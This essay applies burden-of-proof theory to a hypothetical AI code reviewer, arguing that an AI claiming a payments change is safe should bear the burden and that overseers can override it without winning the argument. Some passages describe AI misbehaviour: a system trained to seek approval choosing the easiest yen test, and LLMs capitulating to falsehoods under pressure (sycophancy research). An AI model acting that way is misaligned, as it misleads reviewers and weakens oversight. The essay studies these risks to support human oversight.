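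Supporters reply that the probabilities in a trial are degrees of belief based on evidence, which people can estimate from experience and common sense when no statistics exist. The estimates need not be exact. If a reviewer thinks the change is between 60 and 80 percent likely to be safe, it falls short of the required 90 percent. If the range is 80 to 97 percent, the formula is inconclusive, and the reviewer needs more evidence or a less burdensome precaution.

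This reply deals with the lack of exact figures, but a judgment can still depend heavily on the starting probability. Günther, who defends probabilistic standards, thinks this may be their most serious problem. In his example, the same evidence raises a judge's probability from 0.13 to 0.91, but from 0.12 to only 0.84. With a threshold of 0.9, the difference of 0.01 in the starting probability changes the verdict.

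His solution for criminal trials uses the presumption of innocence. If the judge needs a 0.9 probability of guilt to convict, the judge should start at 0.1. The odds of guilt then have to rise from 1:9 to more than 9:1, so the evidence must be over 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are not. Applied to the payments review, this would mean treating every change as 90 percent likely to be faulty before looking at the tests, which seems too harsh for a company whose changes are mostly sound.

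Starting from the company's record creates the opposite problem. If 95 of its last 100 changes were safe, the reviewer starts at 0.95, already above the threshold, and could approve the next one without any tests. Günther raises the same objection to starting a criminal trial from statistics. The starting probability also depends on which past changes the reviewer counts. If only 14 of the last 20 changes to currency code were safe, it is 0.7.

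Philosophers discuss a similar difficulty with purely statistical evidence. In one case in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nothing shows which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict one on that evidence. Some defenders of probability respond that a case with so little evidence is suspicious, and that the court should lower the probability when evidence it would expect is missing. This works best when the party making the case is to blame for the gap. It doesn't help much with the prisoners, but it suits the payments review because the AI system could have run a yen test in minutes. For trivial changes, relying on the record may be sensible. Blocking a sound change costs money, but it isn't an injustice like convicting the one innocent prisoner.

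Gordon and Walton's other objection is that arguments are rarely independent. This is a valid objection to careless calculation, but probability theory requires independence only for shortcuts such as multiplying the separate probabilities in the *Collins* case, and the theory itself explains why that calculation was wrong. A correct calculation, however, needs more information. The reviewer would have to estimate how likely the yen test is to pass given that the euro tests passed, both for a safe change and for a faulty one, and may have little basis for doing so.

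Gordon and Walton's own weights are open to a similar complaint, since nothing in their model makes 0.7 a better weight for the test results than 0.3. Hahn and Oaksford argue in the journal *Informal Logic* that there can be a theory of how strong an argument ought to seem, so the answer need not be arbitrary. They base their own theory on probability.

The two approaches can also work together. Prakken takes no side on which models legal evidence better, but he argues that even people who adopt the probabilistic one need arguments to discuss the analysis. If the AI system reports that the change is 97 percent likely to be safe, the reviewer can ask what starting probability it used and whether it treated related tests as independent. It also matters who builds the analysis. Spaić (2026) objects to probabilistic models of whole criminal cases, whether an expert or a judge builds them, and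 describes the forensic adviser as a "hidden co-author". An AI system that supplied the probabilities for its own claim would have at least as much influence on the outcome as that adviser.

For the payments review, it makes sense to use the cost formula to decide how much proof to require and which precautions are worth taking, since this needs only rough probabilities. The limit on the strongest remaining doubt should also apply, because a good overall record can produce a high probability even if the question about yen is unanswered.

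### A proof the reviewer can use

In Gordon and Walton's model, an argument counts only if someone has put it forward and the audience accepts its premises. Even if a proof exists, a party has not met its burden of proof if the audience would have to solve a hard problem to construct that proof from the material it has received.

If the AI system answered the question about yen by handing over the full source code and 40,000 lines of logs, the reviewer could in principle work out from the code whether yen payments are correct. But the reviewer would have to find the relevant lines, work out how they interact and consider every kind of invoice, which may be harder than writing the change was. The system would do better to show an invoice for 5,000 yen, the payment the new program makes, and the bank's rule that yen amounts have no decimal places. The reviewer could check these in a few minutes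 and would know exactly what they proved, though they would prove only that the program handles one kind of invoice correctly.

Finding a proof can be much harder than checking it. Perhaps nobody can find the two large primes whose product is a given 600-digit number, but any computer can multiply them once someone supplies them. An AI system may therefore reason in ways the reviewer can't follow, as long as the reviewer can check the result. For example, it might search millions of possible invoices for the few most likely to expose a conversion error, then show the program's payment for each. The reviewer can check those payments without understanding the search, but a claim that these were the hardest cases would need separate support.

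The system's explanation doesn't have to match the way it reached its conclusion, as long as the premises are true and support the claim. But if the system says "I analyzed the conversion code and found no problem," the reviewer has to rely on its judgment, so the claim also depends on the system being good at finding such problems. Evidence of that might come from earlier changes in which engineers planted conversion errors without telling the system.

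In formal verification, software checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The reviewer does not have to read the proof, but does have to accept that the checking software works and that the specification is correct. If the specification wrongly gives yen two decimal places, a program proved to meet it will make the same mistake.

How hard a problem is depends on who has to solve it. Gordon and Walton let the rules of the dialogue determine the audience, so the company could require the system to convince an engineer who knows the payments code rather than a manager who cannot read it. The company should choose that person before the system presents its case, or it may be tempted to pick whoever is easiest to convince. It should also consider how much time the person has, since an argument that takes a good engineer two days to check is of little use to a busy reviewer.

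This condition will sometimes block a sound change, because an AI system may be right about the conversion code for reasons it can't express in a form anyone at the company can check. This loss belongs in C2, the cost of wrongly rejecting a claim, and it could grow if AI systems become much better than their reviewers at judging code. A company could reduce the loss by giving more weight to the system's record on similar changes, if that record is reliable. A trial release to a few suppliers would also help, since people can check the payments without following the system's reasoning.

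## Who should carry the burden

So far the AI system has had the burden of persuasion only because the company assigned it that burden. The company needs reasons for that choice, since a developer who wants the change released tonight could fairly ask why the reviewer shouldn't have to find a fault first.

*Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs* (Walton, 2010) discusses a case from Wigmore in which it seems obvious who should carry the burden. A man gets out of his car on a crowded sidewalk and picks up a purse, and a stranger claims it. The finder is in doubt, so he holds on to the purse and asks for proof. The stranger's answer doesn't convince him, but when the stranger describes exactly what is inside, the finder hands it over.

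When a stranger claims a purse that someone else has found, there are three reasons to put the burden of proof on the stranger. The stranger made the claim. An owner can easily describe the contents, while the finder cannot show that the purse belongs to somebody else. Giving it to the wrong person would also be hard to undo. In other cases, such reasons can conflict.

### Four grounds for placing the burden

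The most familiar rule is that whoever asserts must prove. Under this rule, the AI system bears the burden because it said the change is safe, and the reviewer bears none because they only asked about currency conversion. But Bodlović (2020) points out in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* that the rule is ambiguous. It could put the burden on whoever speaks first, whoever says something controversial, or whoever makes a positive claim.

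The last reading, which puts the burden on whoever makes the positive claim, causes trouble here. "Safe to release" amounts to "contains no serious fault", which is a negative claim, while "there is a bug" is a positive one, so a developer could use the rule to make the reviewer find the bug. People usually defend this reading by saying that nobody can prove a negative. Several philosophers Bodlović cites disagree, and they seem right about the payments program, as long as the negative claim is limited. If the company pays in six currencies, the system can test each one and go a long way toward showing that the program converts none of them wrongly.

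Another reason to give someone the burden of proof is that they depart from accepted opinion. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, give the examples of someone who announces cold fusion and someone who alleges that the Crimean War was faked. Nobody has time to investigate every improbable claim, so the person who makes one should first say why it deserves attention. In the payments review, it is accepted opinion that yen has no decimal places, so the reviewer need not argue for it. It is less clear who departs from accepted opinion on whether the change is safe. The reviewer does if engineers at the company normally trust changes that pass all the tests, but the AI system does if they trust only the old program, which has paid suppliers correctly for years.

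The burden may also go to whoever has better access to the evidence. In one of Bodlović's examples, David claims to have paid for the last round of drinks, but Luke paid and has the receipt in his pocket. Although David started the argument, it will end soonest if Luke has to produce the receipt. Aijaz and colleagues give the same reason for why tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their own income. An AI system has the logs and can run more tests, so access to evidence usually puts the burden on the system. The burden can fall on the reviewer for a particular point, for example if a Japanese supplier's contract sets an unusual rounding rule and only the reviewer can open the contract.

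Access to the evidence is a weaker reason for giving a party the burden if that party has a motive to hide the evidence. The seller of a used car knows it best, but Bodlović, following the philosophers Dare and Kingsbury, suggests that the burden may belong with the buyer, who wants the truth. An AI system whose training rewarded approvals would be in a similar position to the seller. The buyer's burden is limited, though. Aijaz and colleagues take "buyer beware" to mean that someone who isn't sure a car is roadworthy shouldn't buy it. The buyer has to investigate before paying, but can walk away without proving that the car is bad.

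The remaining ground for assigning the burden is the harm a mistake could do. Walton describes a dispute over imported drug ingredients that arose after contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, killed patients. A member of a congressional committee complained that American regulators had to show at the border that a shipment was unsafe, and suggested that the importer should have to show it was safe. The *precautionary principle* in environmental law extends this idea. As Walton roughly defines it, if an action might cause severe or irreversible harm, and there is no conclusive evidence that it won't, those who favor the action bear the burden.

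The table applies the four grounds to variations on the payments review. It assumes that engineers at the company normally trust a change that passes all the tests.

| Situation | Assertion | Accepted opinion | Access to evidence | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system says that the change is safe, and no test covers yen. | System | Reviewer | System | System |
| The reviewer says that the change mishandles yen. | Each for its own claim | Reviewer | System | System |
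| The old program pays every supplier twice, and the system says that its change is a safe fix. | System | Reviewer | System | Reviewer, if they want to delay |
| Only the reviewer can open a contract with an unusual rounding rule. | System | Reviewer | Reviewer, for the contract | System |

If the engineers trusted only the old program, all four grounds would put the burden on the same party in the first situation. Where the grounds conflict, counting them would be a poor way to decide, because they are reasons for different things. Better access is a reason to make a party bring evidence, which is the burden of production, but not to make that party lose if the evidence is inconclusive. The reviewer should therefore open the contract that contains the rounding rule, but the system should then have to show that the program follows the rule. The harm a mistake would cause bears directly on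 who should lose when doubt remains, which is the burden of persuasion.

### Whether the burdens should be equal

All four grounds can leave one side with more to prove than the other. Some argumentation theorists object to this when both sides have taken a position. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser belong to the pragma-dialectical school, which treats argument as a joint discussion meant to resolve a difference of opinion. Bodlović quotes their rule that when two parties hold contradictory standpoints, "each party has a burden of proof for his own standpoint". If one claim is positive and the other negative, the only effect is that the party with the positive claim goes first.

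If whoever makes a claim must support it, a reviewer who says "this change mishandles yen" has to support that statement, and the AI system has to support "safe to release". If both fail, neither has established anything, which seems a fair verdict on the discussion. But the company still has to decide whether to release the change tonight, and equal burdens don't determine that. It needs a default rule for cases where neither side has supported its claim.

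The pragma-dialectical rule fits a broader view called *dialectical egalitarianism*, which the philosopher Michael Rescorla set out in 2009. On this view, once people agree to reason together, anyone whose claim is challenged has to support it, however obvious it is. The rival view, *dialectical foundationalism*, protects uncontroversial claims and penalizes eccentric challenges.

Rescorla argues that egalitarianism doesn't make ordinary conversation impossible, even though it lets anyone demand proof of anything, because people are free to decline the discussion. If he gives his name at a party and a stranger demands that he justify it, he can refuse without violating the norms of reasoning, just as someone can refuse a game of chess without violating the rules of chess. He also says that someone who challenges the statement "I have a physical body" doesn't have to prove anything, but should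 explain which premises they would accept, so that the speaker has something to argue from. Even if the challenger doesn't do this, the speaker's obligation to justify the statement remains.

Aijaz and colleagues reply that in an ordinary conversation the speaker's obligation is so light that the challenger has the heavier one. The speaker's obligation would become substantial only among people with a reason to discuss whether the speaker has a body. In a payments review, the reviewer plainly has a reason to discuss yen. Refusing to defend a claim also has greater consequences in the review than at a party. If the AI system won't support its claim about conversion, it violates no norm of reasoning, but the reviewer has no more evidence than before and shouldn't release the change.

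In a 2008 paper, Dare and Kingsbury accept that burdens can be uneven but think legitimate cases are "much less common than is typically supposed". They expect the burdens to be even when people are arguing only to find out the truth. Aijaz and colleagues think the two sides of this dispute have mostly been discussing different burdens. An *attitudinal burden* is a requirement to have enough evidence for a view one holds or acts on. A *dialectical burden* is a requirement to present evidence as part of deciding something. They compare the difference to a visa, which a foreigner may need to be in the United States but has to show only at certain places, such as an airport.

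On their account, an attitudinal burden is uneven only if some possible mistakes are worse than others. They adapt an example from Dare and Kingsbury, in which a man comes to clean his brother's gutters with a ladder that is too short. His brother has a longer one, and the man wonders whether it is safe. He needs good evidence that it is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that it is unsafe.

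By contrast, a man who is late for an appointment and comes to an unexpected fork in the road should need no stronger evidence to go left than to go right, because either wrong turn would be equally bad. People who want only the truth are in the same position, because whatever makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount.

Aijaz and colleagues therefore agree with Dare and Kingsbury about attitudinal burdens, which they think is the kind Dare and Kingsbury had in mind. Dialectical burdens are uneven much more often, because people have limited time and shouldn't keep revisiting the same questions. Suppose the man at the fork finds good evidence that his appointment is to the left. The standard for each direction is still the same, but a companion who now says "right" should explain why the man should reconsider. The companion would not have this burden if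 the evidence made "left" only slightly more likely.

When working out whether the program converts yen correctly, the reviewer is like the man at the fork and should follow the evidence in either direction. In the same review, the reviewer is also like the man with the ladder when deciding whether to release the change.

Aijaz and colleagues add that the weight of a dialectical burden depends on how strict the standard is, how pressing the obligation is, and how easily the party can meet it. They discuss an anecdote in which a man told the pianist Edward Steuermann after a concert about his essay proving that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. When Steuermann said that he did, the man called him a liar. With a piano nearby, Steuermann could easily have defended his honesty. Similarly, if an AI system can run a yen test in a few minutes, its burden may not be heavy even if the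 standard is strict.

Bodlović also asks what people must do when they reject a claim that has a presumption in its favor. On the standard view, they have to prove their case. He thinks this depends on the kind of presumption, and he works out the difference in an earlier conference version of his paper, *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations* (2020).

A *cognitive presumption* is a claim presumed true because it is the most plausible view available, such as "the Earth is round". Someone who rejects it may argue against it or explain their position, for example by alleging that the government fabricated the evidence. The explanation won't persuade anyone, but it shows the other side what they have to answer.

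A *practical presumption* is the safer assumption to act on when the facts are uncertain and time is short. In Bodlović's example, Mark and Alice have been invited to a party but don't know whether John, whom they can't stand, will be there. Their train is about to leave, so they presume that he will be and plan to stay at home. If Alice says she read in the tea leaves that John won't come, she has explained her view but hasn't given Mark a reason he can accept, so they will still stay at home. Bodlović thinks that in such cases the person who rejects the presumption should offer an argument, meaning reasons that the other side accepts or is likely to accept.

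If a faulty release would do far more harm than a delay, the change in the payments review should wait by default. An AI system that replies, "My analysis of the code indicates that it is correct," has explained its confidence but may not have given the reviewer a usable reason to approve the change. A passing test against the bank's own figures can change the decision. The system's analysis is presumably better evidence than a guess, but it can't change the decision until the reviewer has some idea of how much better.

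The company might instead presume that tested changes are safe because nearly all of them have been. This is a cognitive presumption, so the reviewer could reject it by explaining, for instance, that the tests were written before the company's first contract in Japan.

### Suggesting a release and recommending one

An AI system may suggest an option, such as "You could release the change tonight," without claiming that the change is safe. Theorists disagree about whether such a suggestion carries any burden of proof.

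Walton distinguishes persuasion, in which someone defends a claim, from deliberation, in which people work out together what to do. Deliberation starts from a question, such as where to go for dinner, and nobody has a position to defend yet. He therefore holds that there is no burden of proof at the start. The burden arises when someone proposes something as the best solution, because the discussion then turns into persuasion and the proposer has to defend the proposal or withdraw it.

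*Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) reports that Walton and his coauthors later wrote, more starkly, that deliberation has no burden of proof. They added that someone who fails to defend a proposal shouldn't have to withdraw it, because new information may support it or the alternatives may run out.

Godden and Wells agree that nobody has a burden before taking a position, but they hold that a proposal does commit the proposer to something. They also distinguish two acts that Walton sometimes treats as one. *Proposing* an option means offering it as something the group might do, while *recommending* it means saying the group should do it. Someone who suggests a restaurant that closed last year has made a bad suggestion, even if they never said it was the best choice.

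On this account, someone who proposes an action must be ready to show that the group may or can take it, and someone who recommends it must be ready to show that the group should. Godden and Wells list four kinds of possibility that a proposer may have to show, which they call worldly, deontic, instrumental and practical. For a release, the proposer might have to show, in that order, that the new program can run on the company's servers, that the company's rules permit the release, that it would fix the late payments it is meant to fix, and that someone is available tonight to carry it out.

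An AI system that only suggests a release should be able to answer these questions, but it doesn't have to show that releasing tonight is better than waiting. If the company forbids releasing untested payment code, the missing yen test could rule the option out. Otherwise, the system can still mention the option, though the missing test is a reason not to choose it. A system that recommends the release must address the missing test whether or not the company has such a rule, and must compare the release with alternatives, such as releasing the change for dollar payments only.

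Calling a change "safe to release" is stronger than a suggestion but weaker than a recommendation. A safe change may still not be worth releasing in the busiest week of the year. But the system is denying that the release carries a serious danger, so it should have to support that claim even if it recommends nothing.

The company can't rely on the wording to tell whether the system is mentioning an option or recommending it. If "You could release now" is the only option on the screen, just above an approval button, many reviewers will take it as a recommendation, and the company should hold the system to the heavier burden of proof that a recommendation carries.

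Keeping suggestions that nobody has defended is also risky. Godden and Wells point out that in persuasion, others are entitled to rely on an indefensible claim if it is not withdrawn, and see no good reason to treat proposals differently. An engineer on the night shift who finds "release now" among the options may assume that someone has dealt with currency conversion. Godden and Wells allow proposers to limit their commitment by acknowledging a proposal's weaknesses, so the system could keep the option on the list if it marked the yen question as open.

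### The argument for placing the burden on the AI system

For the claim "safe to release", the grounds that matter most can be combined into one argument:

1. The AI system claims that the change is safe, and the company would act on the claim by releasing the change.
2. Releasing a faulty change would cost considerably more than holding back a sound one.
3. When the possible mistakes differ in cost like this, the company should require good evidence before taking the riskier action, but not before taking the safer one.
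4. The system, or the people who run it, can get evidence about the change more cheaply than the reviewer can.
5. The claim should therefore fail unless the system supports it to the required standard, and the reviewer should not have to show that the change is faulty.

The first premise identifies the claim but is not enough alone because, as Aijaz and colleagues note, people can assert obvious things without having to defend them. The third is the reasoning about the ladder. The fourth answers the complaint that the burden is unfair, though it has exceptions, such as the case of the contract that only the reviewer can open.

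The second premise is the most likely to be false in a particular case. If the old program pays every supplier twice, a night's delay may cost more than an error in converting yen, and then whoever wants to wait should have to justify waiting. The premise also fails when the AI system reports that a change is *unsafe*. Acting on a false warning would only delay a sound release, so the reviewer can reasonably act on a warning that has much less support than a claim of safety would need. The argument therefore applies to only one kind of claim that an AI system makes.

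### Objections and replies

Accepting a reliable speaker's claim without evidence, even when the speaker has barely checked it, may be efficient in conversation, but it is a risky rule for payments. A developer might object that the AI system judges code better than the reviewer does, so the reviewer should defer to it. Aijaz and colleagues do think that reliable speakers have less to prove. In their view, a listener needs a reason to demand evidence when a stranger says his name is Chris, or when someone looks out of the window and reports rain. They think this may hold even when a normally reliable person has barely looked.

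Their own distinction between dialectical and attitudinal burdens suggests a reply. Reliability reduces what the system has to say (its dialectical burden), but the reviewer still needs enough evidence to act on (an attitudinal burden). A good record can supply that evidence if it concerns similar claims. The system must be reliable enough for the decision, not just more reliable than the reviewer. A system that is right about currency code 80 percent of the time is a better judge than a reviewer who would be right 60 percent of the time, but it still falls short of the 90 percent that the company's costs require.

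The objection is stronger if the system is usually right even when it can't show why. If more than 90 percent of the changes the reviewer blocks for lack of proof are sound, they pass the 90 percent threshold as a group, and blocking them all loses money.

In that case the reviewer should start accepting them, but the system has met its burden through its record. The record has to cover changes that the system couldn't support in any other way, since these may be worse than its changes in general. The company could check this by having engineers test a sample of blocked changes.

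A related objection is that the company will reject many correct claims. Critics of the precautionary principle make the same complaint. Walton reports the argument that the principle could create an "impossible burden of proof" for new foods, since nobody can prove with certainty that a new product is safe. The critics also cite cases where they think caution did harm, including a cholera outbreak that they blame on fear of chlorinated water, and a reluctance to add folic acid to food even though folic acid reduces birth defects.

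A company may have good reasons not to demand certainty, but it can lower the standard of proof and still leave the burden on the AI system. It can also narrow the claim the system has to prove. An AI system can't show that a change to a payment program will never cause harm, but it can show that the program pays the right amount on typical invoices in six currencies. If the system fails to prove its claim at first, it can usually run another test, so rejecting a sound claim often delays the change by an hour rather than preventing it.

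Walton, by contrast, concludes that nobody should set the burden higher for one side at the start of a deliberation, even where the public could suffer serious harm. The person who fears the harm must first give at least a scintilla of evidence for it. The other side must then give evidence of safety, and how much depends on how serious and likely the harm is and on the benefits of the action.

In the payments review, this would often lead to the same result. Yen have no decimal places and the tests leave yen out, which is probably enough to require the system to answer. The two approaches differ when nobody has noticed a danger. On Walton's approach, an untested currency doesn't delay the release until someone brings it up. If the system has the burden from the start, it has to show what its tests cover even if nobody asks. That protection seems worthwhile for changes to the amounts suppliers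 receive, but it would be excessive for every small change to the program.

Always requiring proof would be excessive because proof can cost more than the decision is worth. Walton notes that people deliberating must always weigh the value of more information against the drawbacks of delay. Suppose a change affects only the wording at the bottom of an invoice, and the reviewer thinks it is 95 percent likely to be right. A mistake would cost $200 to correct, and holding back a good change would cost $50. Releasing the change has an expected cost of $10, against $47.50 for holding it back. Even a perfect test could save only $10, which is less than an engineer's time would cost, so the reviewer should release the change without asking for more evidence.

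A claim shouldn't pass just because proof is expensive. When the reviewer was 85 percent sure that the payments change was safe, holding it back was the cheaper choice, with an expected cost of $8,500. A test that settled the matter would therefore be worth at most $8,500. If the only such test cost $12,000, the company should hold the change back without running the test.

The reviewer also needs a reason to treat a change as minor. The AI system's statement that "this only affects the wording" is another claim, and it could be wrong if the change also touches the code that calculates amounts. The reviewer can check this in a minute by looking at which files the change alters.

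## What the person who challenges owes

Even when the AI system has the burden of proof, the reviewer may owe something too. Saying only "I am not convinced" gives the system little to respond to, while a reviewer who says "this change will misround payments" has made a claim of their own. *The burden of criticism* (Van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) uses its title phrase for a critic's duty to respond when the other side questions the criticism. The critic can sometimes meet this duty with an explanation but at other times needs to give an argument.

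### Doubt, doubt with a reason, and a counter-claim

In an example from van Laar and Krabbe, Bruce tells Wilma that nothing in a test tube is alive, because the tube contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks, "Are you sure?" and Bruce asks why she doubts the investigation. Van Laar and Krabbe consider his question fair, though he may seem to be dodging and still has to support his statement about phosphorus. They think Wilma should answer if she can, since her answer may show what she and Bruce need to settle first.

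Wilma's question expresses only doubt. Van Laar and Krabbe call this a *pure challenge*, a request for an argument that doesn't indicate what kind would help. "I am not convinced" is also a pure challenge, and it gives the reviewer no burden of proof. When the AI system asks what the worry is, the reviewer should explain it if possible. If the reviewer has only a vague sense that the summary is too neat, the system still has to support its claim and can't treat the lack of an explanation as agreement.

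Doubt with a reason is a *bound challenge*, which names something that might undermine the claim. Wilma could ask whether arsenic might be serving the function of phosphorus, and she wouldn't have to show that it is. "What about currency conversion?" is also a bound challenge. But "The tests skip currency conversion" is a claim about the test files, so the system can ask the reviewer to support it. That burden is light if the reviewer can open the files and point out that every invoice is in dollars. If the files include invoices in yen, the system only has to point to them.

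A counter-claim, such as "this change will misround payments", carries a full burden of proof. The reviewer needs an invoice that the program gets wrong, or a line of code that must produce a wrong amount. Without either, they should withdraw the counter-claim, but withdrawing it adds no support to the system's own claim. Counter-claims can distract people from whether the system has proved that claim. If the system shows that the program correctly rounds three invoices in dollars, it may seem to have proved its claim, although nobody has tested invoices in yen.

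A reviewer who only suspects a fault can use what van Laar and Krabbe call a *weak denial*, such as "As far as you've shown, payments may still come out wrong." The reviewer thereby tells the system that its case will probably fail, but makes no claim about what the code does.

Giving a reason for a challenge usually helps both sides. *Criticism in need of clarification* (van Laar, 2013) discusses the challenge "Why? Says who?", which doesn't reveal whether the critic would accept an expert's opinion, the word of someone in a position to know, or evidence that most people agree. An AI system that has to guess may write a page of expert opinion when the reviewer wanted a test.

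Van Laar and Krabbe describe the critic's reason as "strategic advice" because it tells the other side what it has to refute. This is a drawback if the AI system's training rewarded approval more than accuracy. If the reviewer says that one passing yen test would be enough, such a system might choose the easiest yen invoice. The reviewer can reduce this risk by saying that the doubt is about yen and then choosing the invoices personally.

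### Whether silence concedes a claim

A reviewer may also say nothing about a claim. Walton (2003), in *Is there a Burden of Questioning?*, starts from trials in which juries rejected an expert's testimony that nobody had challenged, contradicted or questioned. He asks what should follow when one side presents an argument and the other moves on to another issue. One possible answer is that the silent side has conceded the argument.

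The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem in a case about a package holiday in Turkey, in which Lord Hodge (2023) gave the judgment. Mr Griffiths had become seriously ill at his hotel and sued the travel company. His expert, a microbiologist, concluded that the hotel's food or drink had probably caused the illness. According to the law report, *TUI v Griffiths* (2025), the company sent the expert written questions but didn't cross-examine him or offer a rival expert. In its closing argument, it then said his evidence was too weak to prove the cause. The Supreme Court ruled for Griffiths because the company should have put its criticisms to the expert while he could still answer them.

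*Uncontroverted Expert Evidence* (Dixon, 2024) lists several exceptions to the duty to challenge an expert, including an obvious mistake in the report and a bold assertion with no reasoning behind it. Reasoning that merely looks inadequate doesn't qualify as a bold assertion. Another exception applies when the expert has already had a sufficient opportunity to respond to criticism, for example by receiving focused written questions and failing to answer them satisfactorily.

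Part of this carries over to the payments review. If the reviewer has noticed that the tests leave out yen, they should say so while the system can still add a test. Otherwise the company may lose a sound change because of a missing test that takes minutes to add. But if the reviewer has asked about yen and the system has replied with two paragraphs on how thorough the tests are, the reviewer has no duty to ask again before rejecting the claim.

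The idea that silence concedes a claim does not carry over to human oversight, since a reviewer has to let many claims pass unexamined. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (Reed and Walton, 2002) describes a milder rule. If an argument is of a recognized type and the respondent finds its premises acceptable, they must accept its conclusion until they ask a critical question. This is reasonable for premises the reviewer has considered, but it would cause problems for those they have not. The company's records should distinguish "accepted" from "not examined", or an engineer reading them later may think someone checked conversion.

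Silence also has risks for people who object but don't make the decision. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, take an example from Wigmore in which one person wants an investor to put money into a property and another opposes it. An investor who remains in doubt won't invest, so the opponent can win without doing anything. But the opponent isn't "absolutely safe", because even a very weak argument might persuade the investor. An engineer on another team who is worried about yen is in the opponent's position. If she keeps quiet, the reviewer may approve the change based on the dollar tests.

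### The challenger who only asks "why?"

Suppose the reviewer answers everything with "why?" The AI system says the change is safe because its tests pass, including one that pays an invoice for 5,000 yen. The reviewer asks why that test shows anything, and the system explains that the payment matches the bank's rule for yen. The reviewer asks why anyone should trust that rule, and the system says the bank will process the payment under it. The reviewer then asks why the bank would follow its own rules.

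Under dialectical egalitarianism, every claim needs a defense on request, so each of these questions is legitimate. Each answer also contains a new claim, so the exchange has no natural end. The reviewer can keep even a well-tested change waiting forever without learning anything about payments or stating a doubt. One advantage of the view is that the system can't protect a weak assumption by calling it obvious.

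On the opposing view, some claims stand by default until someone gives a reason to doubt them. The bank's rule would be one, and the exchange would end there unless the reviewer had, say, a notice that the bank was changing how it handles yen. Van Laar and Krabbe use the term *argued challenge* for challenging a common presumption and arguing that the challenge is appropriate. For example, Wilma could question the assumption that all life needs phosphorus, but she would need to cite something like recent findings.

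Under the default view, the questioning ends, but somebody has to decide which claims stand by default. If the AI system could decide, it might include "the tests cover every currency", which is the claim the reviewer needs to check. A rule allowing only one bare "why?" would also have blocked the second question, why the yen test shows anything. That was a good question, because a test shows little if its expected amount has no connection with the bank's rule.

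For the payments review, the company could combine the two views by listing in advance the facts that stand until someone has a reason to doubt them. These would be facts that don't depend on the change, such as the bank's published rules and the number of decimal places in a yen amount. The system would have to defend anything it says about the change or its tests whenever the reviewer asks, even if the reviewer gives no reason. Some disputes would remain about what belongs on the list, but the reviewer could no longer make the system justify basic facts about banking without a reason to doubt them.

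A question the reviewer is allowed to ask can still be pointless, so before asking another "why?", the reviewer can consider whether any answer would change the decision. If the change would stay blocked however good the answer was, the reviewer has already decided. They may well be entitled to block the change, but they should do so openly, because asking another question suggests that a better answer could still get it released.

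### Stopping the system without winning the argument

Under European law, an overseer should be able to reject an AI system's output regardless of who has the better argument. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article qualifies these requirements with "as appropriate and proportionate", but it doesn't require overseers to give reasons or refute the system first.

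The high-risk areas include hiring, credit, education and the administration of justice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that lawmakers have postponed the duties for these areas to December 2, 2027. A program that pays a company's suppliers probably falls outside them. The company could still adopt the same principle, because a reviewer who had to win the argument before stopping a release could not stop it when the system argued better.

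According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems say that adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output. The paper also describes an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A burden of proof on the challenger would make disagreeing harder for people who already defer too readily.

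Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law may waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum uses where it would be disproportionate. The article requires no such confirmation before an overseer disregards a match.

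A reviewer with the power to stop a system still needs evidence to call it wrong. The entry "blocked, conversion not shown" only describes the state of the evidence. But "blocked, the program miscalculates yen" needs an example of a miscalculated payment, because developers may spend a day looking for the error and the entry may lower the estimate of how often the system's changes are sound.

Article 14 lists disregarding, overriding and reversing the system's output together, but they can require different things of the overseer. A reviewer who disregards the system's calculation of a payment can leave the amount open, but one who replaces 5,000 yen with 50 yen has in effect claimed that 50 is right, and the supplier can fairly ask why. When a decision has only two outcomes, rejecting the system's answer may mean adopting the other. An official who reverses a system's refusal of credit has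 approved the loan, and should have grounds for thinking the applicant can repay it.

Blocking a release also costs money, so the company may ask whether the reviewer is using that power well. The reviewer can reply that the change was about 85 percent likely to be safe and that, given the costs, it needed to be at least 90 percent. A reviewer who can never give even that much explanation may be blocking changes out of habit.

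### What a retraction is worth

Sometimes a challenge makes an AI system give up a correct claim. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) traces earlier work on this problem to Sharma and colleagues, who in 2023 documented *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. In part of that study, the researchers questioned a model's answer and asked whether it was sure. The likely cause of sycophancy was training on human ratings, because the raters preferred agreeable answers. By 2025 other researchers had built tests such as SyconBench and TruthDecay to measure the tendency on a larger scale.

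Sokol and colleagues used much heavier pressure. They began each conversation with one of five obvious falsehoods: the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, or 2 + 2 = 5. After the model rejected the statement, they tried to make it back down without offering any evidence about the topic. In some prompts they appealed to friendship or trust. In others they claimed that the model knew only what was in its training data, used its earlier concessions against it, or attacked its way of arguing. They counted the model as having "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

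The team tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model had five fresh conversations about each falsehood, and all sixteen gave in at least once. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns, and all eight gave in to appeals to friendship or trust. Some of the newer models resisted those appeals but gave in to arguments about the limits of their knowledge or to criticism of how they were arguing.

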